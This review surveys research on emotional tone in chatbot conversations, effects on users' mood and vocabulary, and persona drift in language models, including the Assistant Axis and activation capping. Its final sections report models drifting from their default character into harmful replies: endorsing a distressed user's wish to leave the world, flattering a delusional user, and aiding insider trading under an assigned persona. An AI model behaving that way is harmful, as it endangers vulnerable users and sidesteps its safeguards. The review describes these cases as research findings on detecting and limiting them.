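Researchers don't always use "matching" in the same sense. The benchmark in *Emotional intelligence in large language models is fragmented* (2026) has a score for "emotion matching", which it distinguishes from simple mirroring. In its example, a user is disappointed because her boyfriend cancelled a trip to an amusement park. The reply "That kind of letdown really stings" succeeds, while "Stay positive!" fails. The successful reply acknowledges the disappointment, so a model could do well on this benchmark without matching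 an emotion in the sense used in this report.

To separate the three manners, researchers could ask human coders whose emotion each reply expresses and whether it is stronger than the user's. *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar et al., 2026) reports internal representations of emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5, so researchers may also be able to check which of these are active when the model answers an angry user calmly.

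### Newer assistants and fuller logs

General-purpose assistants seem to match negative emotions less than the Reddit screenshots suggest. *ChatGPT Reads Your Tone and Responds Accordingly* (2025) tested GPT-4 on 156 single prompts, 52 of them negatively worded. Most replies to the negative prompts were neutral or positive, though GPT-4 rated the tone of its own replies. The paper's figures for the share of negative replies range from 12% to 27%.

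Companion chatbots may also do more acknowledging than the Reddit study could show, because it covered only eight emotions. *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations* (2026) scored Replika's replies in 40 conversations using all 28 labels. The most common were curiosity and caring, neither of which was among the eight. However, the users were simulated, and simulated users may not respond to warmth as people do. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran the same experiment with 530 people and with GPT-4o simulating those people. The simulated users valued a model's attempts to build a relationship less than the people did.

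*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports on a four-week trial by MIT and OpenAI that provides complete logs of real users. The researchers asked 981 people to talk to GPT-4o for at least five minutes a day. Among people who typed, an automatic classifier found empathy in an average of 47% of the model's messages and explicit validation of the user's feelings in 15%. Among people who spoke to a version with a professional manner, the averages were 29% and 9%. How much sympathy users receive therefore depends partly on the system prompt and on whether they type or speak.

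*When Chatbots Accommodate* (Chu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared how three chatbots respond to distress. It used 386 conversations between GPT-4.1 and 110 people who talked to it weekly for four weeks, and 145 conversations donated by users of Replika and Character.AI. The median conversation with each chatbot was about 30 turns long. When users described inner distress, GPT-4.1 was 25 to 30 percentage points more likely to give advice than Replika or Character.AI. Replika tended to ask follow-up questions, and Character.AI was more likely than GPT-4.1 to validate the user's feelings.

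Over the four weeks, GPT-4.1 also became less likely to ask a follow-up question when users described inner distress, by about 8 percentage points a week, and more likely to set a boundary or refer them elsewhere. The researchers found no detectable change in how often users expressed distress, so a model's response to much the same emotion can change as its history with a user grows. The study had no category for replies in which the chatbot expressed the same emotion as the user, so it can't show how common this matching was.

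Logs can't show whether a reply changed because of the user's emotion or because of what the user was upset about, but an experiment that varies only the emotion can. In *How Human is AI?* (2026), Bernays, Henriques Pereira and Menges had people ask GPT-4o to write a public statement for a toy company and then ask twice for improvements. They randomly assigned people to sound neutral, angry, blaming or full of praise. Raters scored the improvement from 1 to 5, and the average was 2.84 after neutral requests, 3.53 after anger and 3.70 after praise. Blame made no significant difference.

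So a user's emotion can affect the quality of a model's work, and Li and colleagues found that it can also soften the model's judgement. Neither experiment measured whether the model took on the emotion. The evidence that models match users' emotional tone is still mostly correlational, and GPT-4's replies to negative prompts suggest that an assistant's default cheerfulness often outweighs any tendency to match.

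### Happier messages by the end of a chat

If users follow the model's tone, they should become more positive as they talk to a cheerful assistant. Anthropic, which develops Claude, reported in 2025 that users typically became more positive during conversations about coaching, counselling, companionship and relationships. According to eWeek, the sample was 131,484 emotional conversations drawn from 4.5 million chats.

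Users have other reasons to sound happier at the end, though. Someone who wants help usually starts by describing a problem and may finish by saying thank you. Someone who found the chat useless may close the window without writing anything. Anthropic had no comparison group, so its analysis can't show that Claude's tone caused the change. Anthropic researcher Miles McCain said in Axios' *How Claude became an emotional support bot* (2025) that the researchers couldn't claim lasting emotional benefits, but that the absence of clear negative spirals was reassuring. Still, an average improvement could hide a few conversations in which both sides escalate.

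Users of a support bot on the chat platform Discord became more neutral as the conversation went on, especially if their first post was very emotional, according to *Comparative Analysis of Human vs. AI-powered Support in VRChat Communities on Discord* (2026). The bot stayed neutral or slightly positive throughout, so the users may have been following its tone. But a milder message is likely to follow a very emotional one whoever replies, and people whose technical problem is solved have less reason to be upset.

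Users can also move away from a chatbot's tone. On the Chinese social network Weibo, a chatbot called Comment Robert replies to people's posts. *Is AI mingling or bullying me?* (2025) compared the sentiment of users' original posts with the sentiment of what they wrote after the chatbot replied. Many who had sounded unhappy became more positive after an upbeat reply, but some who had sounded positive became angry or frustrated, even when the reply was supportive.

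*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) found that when either side expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long. As with similarity in wording, average warmth could therefore rise with length just because warmer conversations last longer.

*GenAI-DBT* (2026) avoids most of these problems by reporting a randomised pilot study of mindfulness training. Some people used a standard chatbot, and others used one based on dialectical behaviour therapy, which teaches people to manage strong emotions. The sentiment of users' messages rose by 4.28 points with the therapy-based chatbot and 1.59 with the standard one, so a chatbot's design can make users write more positively. *GenAI-DBT* notes that this doesn't establish a change in how they felt. For example, an exercise in noticing something pleasant could lead people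 to write cheerful messages without cheering them up.

### How people feel after a chat

The best evidence on mood comes from people's own ratings in a large randomised trial. For *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) recruited 2,028 UK adults to talk to a version of Llama 3.1 for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They controlled the model's warmth with a steering vector, a direction added to its internal activations while it runs. A prompt would have been less reliable, because a model prompted to be cold may become warmer as the user talks to it.

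Each participant got one of five versions of the model: two warmer than the ordinary one, two colder, and one unchanged. About half the participants discussed personal and emotional topics and rated their mood before and after each conversation. Those with a warmer model ended up 2.53 percentage points higher on the mood scale than those with a colder one, after adjusting for their mood beforehand. Since the versions were assigned at random, participants' own mood can't explain the difference.

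The effect is small, and part of it may come from cold models making people feel worse, because the comparison leaves out the unchanged model. The effect also faded over the month. Mood after talking to a warm model fell by 0.12 points per session, while the fall of 0.04 points for cold models wasn't statistically significant. If both trends are real, the gap shrank by about 1.5 points.

The trial doesn't show that people took on the emotion in the model's messages. The warm versions also joked, talked about themselves, claimed to have had experiences and expressed interest in the user, any of which could make a chat more pleasant. The Facebook experiment found that emotion does spread between people through text, but the effect was tiny. To test whether it spreads from model to user, researchers would need to change only the emotion in the model's messages and see whether users expressed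 that emotion more than other emotions.

Fang and colleagues came closer to this in the MIT and OpenAI trial, which randomly assigned participants to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice. Automatic ratings confirmed that the engaging voice was happier and more positive. People who talked to it disclosed more information and thoughts than those with the neutral voice, but about the same amount of feeling, and they used no more emotional words, perhaps fewer. This is evidence against users simply matching the model's tone, although the voice also affected what they talked about. They chatted more casually with the engaging voice and asked the neutral one for more advice.

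Two smaller studies suggest that a model's manner can matter without users copying it. *Every(bot) Makes Mistakes* (2026) describes an experiment by Cox and colleagues in which a polite chatbot provoked the least anger and a direct one drew negative reactions. In *Listening and Mirroring* (Gomez, Khan and colleagues, 2026), 20 people talked to a virtual-reality counsellor whose words came from GPT-4o mini. They found the counsellor more empathetic when its replies acknowledged their feelings, but copying their smiles, frowns and posture didn't reliably have this effect. Acknowledgement may therefore do more than mirroring to make people feel understood, though the study didn't test whether it improved their mood.

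### Wellbeing over weeks

People can feel better after every chat and still be no happier at the end of the month. In the steering trial, warm and cold models led to the same emotional health after four weeks, measured by questionnaires on depression, anxiety and general wellbeing. The estimated difference was zero (95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.05 standard deviations), so any real effect was probably very small. Social health, which covered loneliness and social connection, did not differ significantly either.

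People who discussed emotional topics with the model for a month had slightly worse emotional health than those who debated UK policy, by 0.06 standard deviations. Kirk and colleagues also compared both groups with people who had talked to the model only once. The policy group had better emotional health than the one-time users, while the emotional group was no different. The gap may therefore exist because discussing policy helped, rather than because discussing emotions did harm. However, the comparison with one-time users is weaker because participants weren't randomly assigned between the two studies.

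Claims about chatbots and loneliness often start from the MIT and OpenAI trial, whose participants were slightly less lonely and socialised slightly less after four weeks. Fang and colleagues point out that everyone in the trial used a chatbot, so a holiday or a change of season could have caused either change. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) lists the questions the researchers registered in advance, which cover loneliness, socialising, emotional dependence and problematic use, but not people's mood after a chat.

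People who spent more time with the chatbot each day were lonelier at the end of the study, even after adjusting for how lonely they were at the start. Participants chose how long to talk beyond the required five minutes, so this correlation doesn't show that talking more made them lonelier. A bad month, for example, might have made someone both lonelier and more likely to talk to the chatbot.

The comparison between voice and text is better because the researchers randomly assigned participants to one or the other. After adjusting for time spent, voice users were slightly less lonely than text users. But voice led people to spend longer with the chatbot, averaging 5.6 minutes a day with the neutral version and 6.2 with the engaging one, compared with 4.4 for text. If time with the chatbot makes people lonelier, adjusting for it removes part of voice's effect and makes voice look better than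 it was. Voice's advantage also disappeared among heavy users.

*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) compared people who talked to a companion chatbot with people who played word games instead, both for at least ten minutes a day over three weeks. The chatbot had no significant effect on loneliness, social health or relationships, but its users reported a stronger desire to connect with others after one week and after two.

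## What users keep after the conversation ends

A chat leaves the model's weights unchanged, but the user may come away with a new word, opinion or habit. People can go on using a chatbot's words for at least a few minutes after a conversation. Words that ChatGPT uses unusually often have also become more common in speech and writing since its release in November 2022. It is not yet clear how much this short-term carryover has contributed to the wider change, because nobody has tracked the vocabulary of individual speakers over months of chatbot use.

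### AI-associated words in speech

Language models use some words, such as "delve", "boast" and "meticulous", much more than people do. A writer can paste text containing "delve" into a report without adopting the word, so unscripted speech is better evidence of whether people's own vocabulary has changed.

Anderson, Galpin and Juzek (2025), in *Model Misalignment and Language Change*, collected 22.1 million words from 17 conversational podcasts, mostly about science and technology. They took equal numbers of episodes from each podcast before and after 2022. They counted uses of 20 words that earlier research had linked to language models, and of 87 synonyms for comparison.

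The AI-associated words became about 23% more common on a weighted average. The synonyms rose by about 3%, which could be due to chance. "Surpass" and "boast" more than doubled, but "realm" and "crucial" became significantly less common, although models overuse both. "Delve" rose by 47%, but only from about 31 uses to 50, so the increase wasn't statistically significant.

Some of the rise may have nothing to do with talking to chatbots. "Align" became more common, perhaps because people in technology now talk about aligning AI with human values. Lex Fridman's podcast also supplied 21% of the words in the earlier period and 31% in the later one, so the speech habits of one host and his guests affect the results more after 2022. Anderson and colleagues note that some of these words were already becoming more popular, and that they could not estimate what would have happened without ChatGPT.

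Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, tried to make that estimate. Their study, which they have since extended to April 2026, covers 824,634 podcast episodes that a classifier judged to be spontaneous conversation. They used the synthetic control method, which works like this for "delve":

1. Have GPT models edit texts that people wrote before ChatGPT existed, and score each word by how much more often it appears in the edited versions.
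2. Take words that the models neither favour nor avoid, leaving out those closest in meaning to "delve". Keep the 100 whose use followed the most similar course before ChatGPT's release.
3. Weight these words so that their average tracks "delve" as closely as possible up to the release.
4. Continue the weighted average past the release. This estimates how common "delve" would have been without ChatGPT, and the gap between the estimate and the real figure is the effect.
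5. Repeat the procedure for each of the 100 comparison words. If many of them show an equally sharp break, the result for "delve" may be chance.

Between 13 and 18 months after the release, the share of science and technology episodes containing "delve" was 44% above the weighted-average estimate (95% confidence interval 22% to 63%), equivalent to 1.44% of episodes instead of a predicted 1%. None of the 100 comparison words showed such a sharp break. Use of "delve" rose by a little over 30% in education and business podcasts and by 9% in a sample from all categories, but fell slightly in sports podcasts. Of the 36 words that GPT models favoured most, 28 became more common, 13 of them clearly so.

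Yakura and colleagues also found that "delve" became more common in a set of 360,445 academic talks on YouTube. This is weaker evidence of a changed habit, because academics often script their talks and may use a model to write the scripts.

The use of "delve" then declined. In the last six months of the data, it was 15% below the estimate in science and technology podcasts and 35% below it in the sample from all categories. Newer models use the word less, but that alone should only have returned its use to the old level. Yakura and colleagues suggest that speakers began to avoid the word after it became known as a sign of AI, which would be divergence of the kind Giles described.

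Neither podcast study follows individual speakers. Guests change from one episode to the next, so a rise in "delve" could mean that the same people started saying it or that different people came on. The researchers also don't know who used ChatGPT. A guest could have picked up the word from a model indirectly, through an article it helped write or through a colleague, rather than from their own chats.

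The timing makes a long-running trend an unlikely explanation. Yakura and colleagues repeated their analysis as if ChatGPT had come out on each of 28 earlier dates, and found no acceleration in the use of words typical of ChatGPT. It is harder to rule out another change at about the same time, such as a shift in what technology podcasts discuss. The method also assumes that ChatGPT didn't affect the comparison words, which nobody can guarantee.

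### Pasted text and changed habits

AI-associated words have spread much faster in scientific writing than in speech, often because a model wrote or edited the text. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) cites an estimate that models had processed at least 13.5% of biomedical abstracts published in 2024.

The change also appears in news writing and in languages other than English. In *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages*, Juzek (2026) had GPT-4.1 mini complete up to 100,000 news sentences in each language, then compared its endings with the originals to find the 20 words it overused most. Between 2020–21 and 2023–24, these words became 15.1% more common in news writing on average, while comparison words became 4.5% less common. The overused words became more common in 26 languages and less common in eight.

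Juzek's archive consists of separate sentences in shuffled order, so it can't show whether a journalist thought of a word, accepted it from a model or pasted in the whole sentence.

Bekkerman, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science*, searched 2.5 million full scientific papers for words whose usage trends changed after 2022. Of the 14,484 common words they tested, about 7% changed: 796 surged, 199 declined, and 71 rose and then dropped, including "delve", which peaked in 2024. They call this total of slightly over a thousand negligible because the papers contain tens of millions of different words, but most of those are presumably names and rare technical terms.

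The words declining in papers include "good" and "happen", which models tend to replace when they edit. Yakura and colleagues looked for a similar decline in podcasts, among the words that ChatGPT uses less than people do, and didn't find one. We would expect this difference if models are removing plain words from papers, while speakers who pick up new words keep their old ones.

In *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?*, Miletić and Falk (2026) tested the effect of editing with a language model. They asked GPT-3.5 to improve 3,000 passages from papers written before ChatGPT, then compared its changes with the differences between older and newer papers in computational linguistics. The two sets of changes had much in common, including a shift toward more complex words, and Miletić and Falk attribute the newer style to the use of models. But a researcher who had learned the style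 from ChatGPT would write the same way without its help, so although the similarity suggests that the style came from models, it doesn't show whether researchers used them to write the newer papers.

Differences between websites also suggest that people paste in model-written text. In *Where Language-Model Vocabulary Rose on Stack Exchange*, Liu (2026) studied 3.8 million answers on 170 question-and-answer sites. Use of 56 AI-associated words rose about 14% above its earlier trend. The rise was about 29% relative to comparable words on the third of sites where people edited the fewest answers, and there was no rise on the third where they edited the most.

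If contributors everywhere had absorbed ChatGPT's vocabulary, the words should have become more common on both kinds of site. Contributors could have edited them out, but the difference also appeared among unedited answers. The simplest explanation is that people pasted fewer model-written answers on some sites than on others, but this is a guess because Liu couldn't see who had used a model.

A model can also influence a text without supplying its sentences. In *Reactive Writers* (2026), people wrote essays with an AI assistant that suggested how to continue. The topics of its suggestions predicted the topics of the finished essays, even after the researchers controlled for text the writers had accepted directly. But the writers had the assistant throughout, so this doesn't show that they would bring up the same topics the next day without it.

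Habits formed while working with a model can persist briefly after the help ends. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) reports an experiment in which 168 people answered reading comprehension problems, about half of them with an AI assistant. Everyone did the last three problems alone. Those who had lost the assistant solved 76% of them, compared with 89% for those who had never had it. The group that had lost the assistant also skipped more problems. They may have become less persistent or just had less practice.

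### Following the same users

*Adopt ≠ Adapt* (Hicke and Tomlinson, 2026) followed 11,905 individual users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot for up to six months in 2024, starting from what was probably each person's first conversation. The study divided each user's active days into quarters and compared the first quarter with the last.

Individual users changed very little. Their messages became 6–10% more complex, measured by sentence length, and they completed at most 2% more of their tasks. They also used the chatbot for a narrower range of purposes over time. Changes across the whole user population in the same period were about three times as large, mostly because new users behaved differently from earlier ones as soon as they arrived.

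The average across a chatbot's users can change because new people join, even if no existing user changes. This is called a composition effect. Suppose 100 people use a chatbot in April, and their sentences average 10 words. By September, the same people average 10.8 words, a rise of 8%. Another 100 people have joined by then, and they have averaged 14 words since their first day. The average across all 200 is now 12.4 words, a rise of 24%. Someone who saw only the two overall averages would think that users had changed three times as much as they had.

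Comparisons between light and heavy users can mislead in a similar way. Hicke and Tomlinson found that the most active Copilot users wrote more complex messages than occasional users, but had done so from the beginning. The difference is therefore not evidence that practice made their messages more complex.

The frequency of "delve" on podcasts could rise in the same way, without any speaker changing how they talk, if hosts began to invite more people who already used the word. Anderson and colleagues compared the same podcasts before and after ChatGPT's release, which rules out new shows as the cause but not new guests. However, to explain the results of Yakura and colleagues, the new guests would have to share many of the words that ChatGPT uses unusually often and start appearing around the time of its release. That seems less likely than a change in the mix of people that alters average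 sentence length.

Hicke and Tomlinson didn't count AI-associated words, so their results don't contradict the podcast studies. Some users could also have changed in opposite directions, cancelling each other out in the averages.

Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno (2026), in *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity*, studied the wording of opening messages from 7,955 WildChat users, identified by anonymised internet addresses. They separated the phrasing of each message from the task. Regular users settled on two to four ways of phrasing a request within about five chats, although they kept bringing new kinds of task. Those who wrote "please" in any of their first five chats used it in 29% of later ones, compared with 2.5% for everyone else.

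Different users' phrasing didn't become more alike, as it should have if talking to ChatGPT had lastingly shifted them all toward its style. This is evidence against a large drift, but the measure could easily miss a few borrowed words, and users have little reason to write "delve" in a request such as "fix this code". WildChat users are also unusual. Hicke and Tomlinson found that they resemble the most active Copilot users, so the WildChat studies of convergence within a chat should be read with caution too.

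Both studies cover only what people write to a chatbot. Branigan's experiments showed that people choose their words differently when they think their partner is a computer, so someone could keep sending a chatbot the same terse requests and still repeat its vocabulary in a meeting.

### What would settle the question

Anderson and colleagues say that stronger evidence would require tracking speakers over time and recording how much AI-generated language they encounter and how their word choices change. Researchers would also need to assign the exposure at random, because people who choose to use a chatbot every day may differ from those who don't.

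To test whether users keep a chatbot's vocabulary, researchers could give everyone a chatbot and vary the words it uses. This would be a better comparison than a group with no chatbot, whose members would still come across AI-written text elsewhere. For a month, half the participants could talk to a model that always uses "repair" and "mug", and the other half to one that uses "fix" and "cup". Researchers would record everyone's conversations with friends or colleagues beforehand, then again a week and several months afterwards. If the two groups' vocabularies diverged and stayed different, the chatbot would be the cause.

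Yakura and colleagues ran a much shorter experiment of this kind, in which 496 people played 12 rounds of a picture-guessing game with a chatbot based on GPT-4o. For each of nine objects, actions and qualities, the chatbot used only one of two synonyms, and the researchers randomly assigned which set of synonyms each participant saw. After each round, participants described the picture aloud. They then did three minutes of unrelated puzzles and described new pictures without a chatbot.

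During the game, participants used the chatbot's word in 61% of cases and the other word in 17%. After the puzzles, the figures were 58% and 23%, so most of the effect remained. When they later had to pick their preferred word for a picture, they chose the chatbot's 63% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Only 15 of the 496 participants had noticed anything about the chatbot's choice of words.

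Because the words were assigned at random, neither topic nor earlier habits can explain this result. But the new descriptions were meant for a future player of the same game, so participants may have kept to words that had already worked in it. They had also said many of these words aloud during the game, which could have strengthened the habit. People may also be more willing to adopt a neutral word like "mug" than one like "delve", which can now make them sound like a chatbot.

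Three minutes is also much shorter than a month. A longer effect is plausible, since syntactic priming lasted a week in one study that Dell and Ferreira reviewed, but that effect was on sentence structure rather than vocabulary. The month-long trials of warm and cold models, and of text and voice, show that people will talk to an assigned chatbot for weeks, but those trials measured mood and wellbeing. Nobody appears to have exposed participants to a chatbot for that long and also recorded how they talk to other people.

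## How a model leaves its default character and returns to it

Persona drift is a change in a model's behaviour during a conversation, away from its default character or an assigned persona. Reversion is a change back toward the default. A single change can be both, as when a model told to be sarcastic slowly turns polite, drifting from its assigned persona and reverting to its default.

Models tend to leave their default character when users confide in them or press them about their inner life, and many answer personal questions differently after a long coding session. These changes seem to depend mostly on what is in the context at the time, and they don't keep growing as the conversation gets longer. Assigned personas, by contrast, often fade gradually. Most of the evidence comes from simulated users or scripted messages, so models may behave differently with real people.

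### Eight rounds with a system prompt

Developers usually assign a persona through the system prompt. In *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs* (2024), Li, Liu and colleagues tested how long models keep following such instructions. They had two copies of Llama 2 70B talk to each other for eight rounds, with one copy playing the user. Each copy had its own system prompt from a set of 100, such as "Always reply in French."

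To check whether the second copy was still following its prompt, the researchers went back to each round, replaced the user's message with a test question and generated a new answer. A short program scored the answer from 0 to 1, for example by estimating the probability that it was in French. The test questions never entered the conversation, so they couldn't influence it.

Over 200 conversations, the model followed its own prompt less and less and began to follow its partner's prompt, which it had never seen. For instance, a model talking to a partner told to be joyful would tend to become more joyful. This may be the same copying from context that affects wording. But Li and colleagues also ran the test with an empty prompt for the simulated user, and concluded that the partner's instructions didn't cause the drift.

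Attention decay is one proposed explanation for why a model drifts from its system prompt over a long conversation. When a model calculates the next token, each attention head divides its attention among the earlier tokens, in shares that add up to 1, so the system prompt's share could shrink as the conversation grows. If a head divided its attention equally, a 100-token prompt would get 10% of it in a context of 1,000 tokens and 5% in a context of 2,000.

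In the attention head that the researchers plotted, however, the prompt's share of attention stayed almost level while the model was writing a reply, then dropped sharply between replies. New text from the other speaker therefore seems to matter more than length alone. In a simplified mathematical model, the researchers showed that a language model's own text stays within a narrow region of its internal representations, while text from outside can widen that region.

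The experiment showed that models from 2023 can drift from their system prompts within eight rounds. It only suggested that attention decay causes the drift. Li and colleagues acknowledge that they observed a correlation, and they plotted attention in a smaller Llama 2 model, with 7 billion parameters. A falling share of attention also doesn't necessarily weaken an instruction. For example, once a model told to write in French has written several replies, it can continue in French by copying them.

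### A direction for the default character

A program can check whether a reply is in French, but no such test exists for a model's whole default character. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked for it inside the model instead. As a model processes a token, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations. A list of numbers can represent a position in space, so the researchers looked for the direction that leads from other characters to the default one. They did this for Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B:

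1. Write five system prompts for each of 275 characters, such as a consultant, a pirate or a ghost, and have the model answer 240 questions under each prompt.
2. Have another model judge whether each answer is in character, and discard those that aren't.
3. Average the activations over the remaining answers to get one position for each character.
4. Ask the same questions with a neutral system prompt or none, and average again to get the default character's position.
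5. Subtract the average position of the characters from the default position. The result is the Assistant Axis.

To place a new reply on the axis, the researchers average its activations and project them onto the axis, which means multiplying each averaged activation by the matching number in the axis and adding up the products. Suppose there were only two activations and the axis were (0.6, 0.8). A reply at (3, 4) would score 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4 = 5, and a reply at (5, 0) would score 3, so the first reply is closer to the default.

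Moving a model's activations along the axis also changes the model's behavior. When Qwen was acting as an economist and was asked where it came from, it normally named the company that developed it. After the researchers pushed its activations away from the default, it said it was born in São Paulo. Pushing activations toward the default made all three models less likely to give harmful answers when a prompt told them to play a harmful character.

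Part of this direction seems to exist before post-training. Lu and colleagues took the direction from post-trained models and applied it to versions of Gemma and Llama that had only been pretrained. Pushing these models toward the default character made them describe themselves more often as therapists, consultants and other helpful people. The default character may therefore build on human roles that models learn from ordinary text.

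### Which conversations move a model

To see how models move along the axis, Lu and colleagues ran simulated conversations of up to 15 turns, 100 in each of four domains. Kimi K2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 played the user. The tested models stayed close to their default character when helping with code or writing, but moved well away from it in therapy-like conversations and in philosophical ones about AI. This happened with every combination of tested model and simulated user.

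The researchers then grouped the user messages by meaning. Requests for a checklist, a technical explanation or an edit kept the model near its default character. It moved away when users confided something painful, demanded to know what its existence felt like, or asked for writing in a distinctive literary voice.

A likely reason is that these messages call for different speakers. In the text that models learn from, somebody like an assistant usually answers a request for a checklist, while a friend is more likely to answer a painful confession. A question about what the air tastes like needs a speaker who can taste. Coding rarely calls for a character other than the default.

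In one alarming result, Qwen called a simulated user whose family was worried about them "a pioneer of the new kind of mind". In another, Llama endorsed a distressed user's wish to leave the world behind. But leaving the default character isn't always harmful. A model playing an angel is about as far from its default as one playing a demon, but the demon gives more harmful answers. In a separate test with 2,750 opening exchanges, a model's distance from the default correlated moderately (0.39 to 0.52) with how often it answered a harmful question in the next turn.

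To keep models near the default, Lu and colleagues developed activation capping, which changes the activations at a layer as follows:

h ← h − v × min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

Here h is the list of activations, v is the axis scaled to length 1, ⟨h, v⟩ is the projection described above, and τ is the lowest projection allowed. If the projection is at least τ, the minimum is 0 and nothing changes. If it is lower, the formula adds just enough of the axis to raise the projection to τ.

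Suppose τ is 4 in the earlier example. The reply at (3, 4) has a projection of 5, so it stays where it is. The reply at (5, 0) has a projection of 3, which is 1 below τ, so it moves by 1 × (0.6, 0.8) to (5.6, 0.8), where its projection is exactly 4. A steering vector would move both replies by the same amount.

The researchers set τ near the default character's typical value and capped eight of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80. This reduced harmful answers by nearly 60% on prompts that assigned a harmful character, with no overall loss on four tests of ability. There is less evidence that capping prevents drift in conversation. When the researchers replayed a few of the worst conversations with capping on, the models hedged about consciousness and encouraged lonely users to talk to other people. But the researchers reused the original user messages, which responded to the uncapped replies,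 so the results don't show how the conversations would have developed with capping on.

### The latest message

The same conversations also provide evidence on whether drift accumulates. Lu and colleagues used numerical summaries of the meaning of 15,000 user messages to predict where on the axis the model's next reply would fall. The latest message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in position (an R² of 0.53 to 0.77), but only 10% of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous reply.

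The researchers found that the user's latest message predicts the model's position relative to its default character better than it predicts the model's latest shift in position. If drift accumulated, the reverse would be true, because each emotional message would push the model another step from its default, and its position would depend on all the earlier steps too. A model far from its default therefore seems to be responding mainly to the kind of message it has just received, and it ends up there because the user's messages have become more intimate or more philosophical.

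On this account, the 10% isn't surprising. If position depends only on the latest message, the change in position depends on the last two messages, which are often alike. For example, if messages explain 65% of position and the effects of consecutive messages have a correlation of 0.55, the latest message should explain only about 10% of the change.

But the result doesn't rule out an effect of earlier turns. A message such as "You're still hedging" makes sense only after several evasive replies, so the latest message reflects some of the history. The analysis also covers all four domains, and a message that shows whether the conversation is about code or grief will predict position even if it predicts little within either domain. A better test would put the same message at the end of different conversations.

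### One question after many coding sessions

In *CONTEXTECHO*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) ran a test of this kind on real coding sessions. They took a snapshot of the context at a given point, asked a copy of the model a question and then discarded the copy.

Their main session came from Claude Code, a program in which a model edits files and runs commands for a programmer. It contained 1,242 user turns and 9,643 agent steps. The researchers gave 12 snapshots of the session to 23 models and asked each model to set the coding aside and answer five questions, such as what its favourite programming language was. For comparison, they asked the same questions after meaningless filler text with the same length and turn structure.

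Claude Sonnet 4.6 rated each answer from 0 to 3, where 3 meant fully in the usual assistant manner. The drift gap is the average score after filler minus the average score after the real session. Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged 2.23 after filler and 1.40 after the real session, a gap of 0.83. Seventeen of the 23 models had a gap of at least 0.30, though one of them, Kimi K2.6, was tested at only one snapshot. Llama 3.3 70B and Claude Opus 4.1 barely changed.

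After filler, a typical answer began with a denial of any personal preferences. After the coding session, Claude Sonnet 4.5 simply chose Python because "the feedback loop is instant". Models still answered factual questions the same way, and their answers to questions like "Who are you?" hardly changed. This drift is milder than speaking as a ghost, and some users may prefer it. But after the coding session, four older Claude models more often broke an instruction to give a single command with no introduction.

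Since the final question was always the same, the difference in answers shows that earlier context matters, but its effect didn't accumulate. Sonnet 4.5 had a gap of 0.68 after one agent step. Sonnet 4.6 had almost none after five steps but also reached 0.68 by step 25, and neither model showed a steady rise over the next 1,475 steps. In a larger test of 57 sessions from 29 donors, the gap was present at the first checkpoint and declined slightly afterwards. It also persisted after compaction, in which the software replaces older parts of the context with a summary, changing by an average of −0.03 across 169 compactions.

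Any real coding session seems to make direct, first-person answers more likely, so this drift doesn't look like adaptation to a particular user. Ding and colleagues tried shuffled sessions and sessions from unrelated work, and their effects differed from the main session's by less than 0.02 points, which could easily be chance. If the models had been adapting to one programmer's habits, the effect should have weakened when the context came from another. Models other than Claude may also have been copying Claude's manner, because Claude had written the assistant's side of the main session. The questions covered only how models talk about themselves, so the models could still have adapted to the user's wording.

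The measured size of the effect depends on which model scores it. Five judge models gave Claude Sonnet 5 average gaps ranging from −0.12 to +0.17 across the 57 sessions. The gap also varies widely among recent models. According to the main judge, it was 1.20 for Claude Opus 5, 0.16 for Claude Fable 5.1 and 0.01 for GPT-6. The judges agreed more on which models drifted most than on the size of the gap.

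Ding and colleagues also checked whether their measure matched the Assistant Axis by steering Qwen 3 32B back toward the default end of the axis after a coding session. The model's activations moved as intended, but its answers didn't return to the usual assistant manner, and their scores even fell slightly. Steering a single layer may not have been enough, since Lu and colleagues found that capping had to cover several. The two measures may also capture different changes, so a model could drift on one but not the other.

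### Back toward the default

If a model's position depends mostly on the latest message, ordinary requests should bring it back to its default character. In an example from Lu and colleagues, the user's first message told Qwen to play an information broker who helps with insider trading. Questions about the broker's background moved the model further from its default, while requests for explanations moved it back. Qwen had complied with all the earlier harmful requests, but after enough requests for explanations, it refused the next harmful one in half of the repeated runs.

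A model can also return to its default character when nobody wants it to. In *The Governance of Human-LLM Interaction*, Reani, Zhang and Tian (2026) gave three models system prompts that made them sarcastic or cold. Each model answered 100 scripts of 100 user messages each, about entertainment, finance, medicine or mental health. DeepSeek-V3 had written the scripts in advance, so the simulated users couldn't react to the replies.

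DeepSeek-V3 also rated every reply on several qualities from 1 to 7, using human ratings as examples. For each quality, the researchers measured the distance between a persona's score and the same model's score on the same message without a persona. Both versions saw the same script, which controls for changes in topic. The researchers averaged the sarcastic persona's distances on harm, negative emotion and inappropriateness, and the cold persona's distances on empathy and human-likeness. The table shows how these averages changed between the early and late parts of the conversation.

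| Model | Sarcastic: early / late | Cold: early / late |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2.78 / 1.16 | 2.71 / 1.96 |
| GPT-4o mini | 2.84 / 1.12 | 2.61 / 2.12 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.80 / 3.65 | 2.97 / 2.51 |

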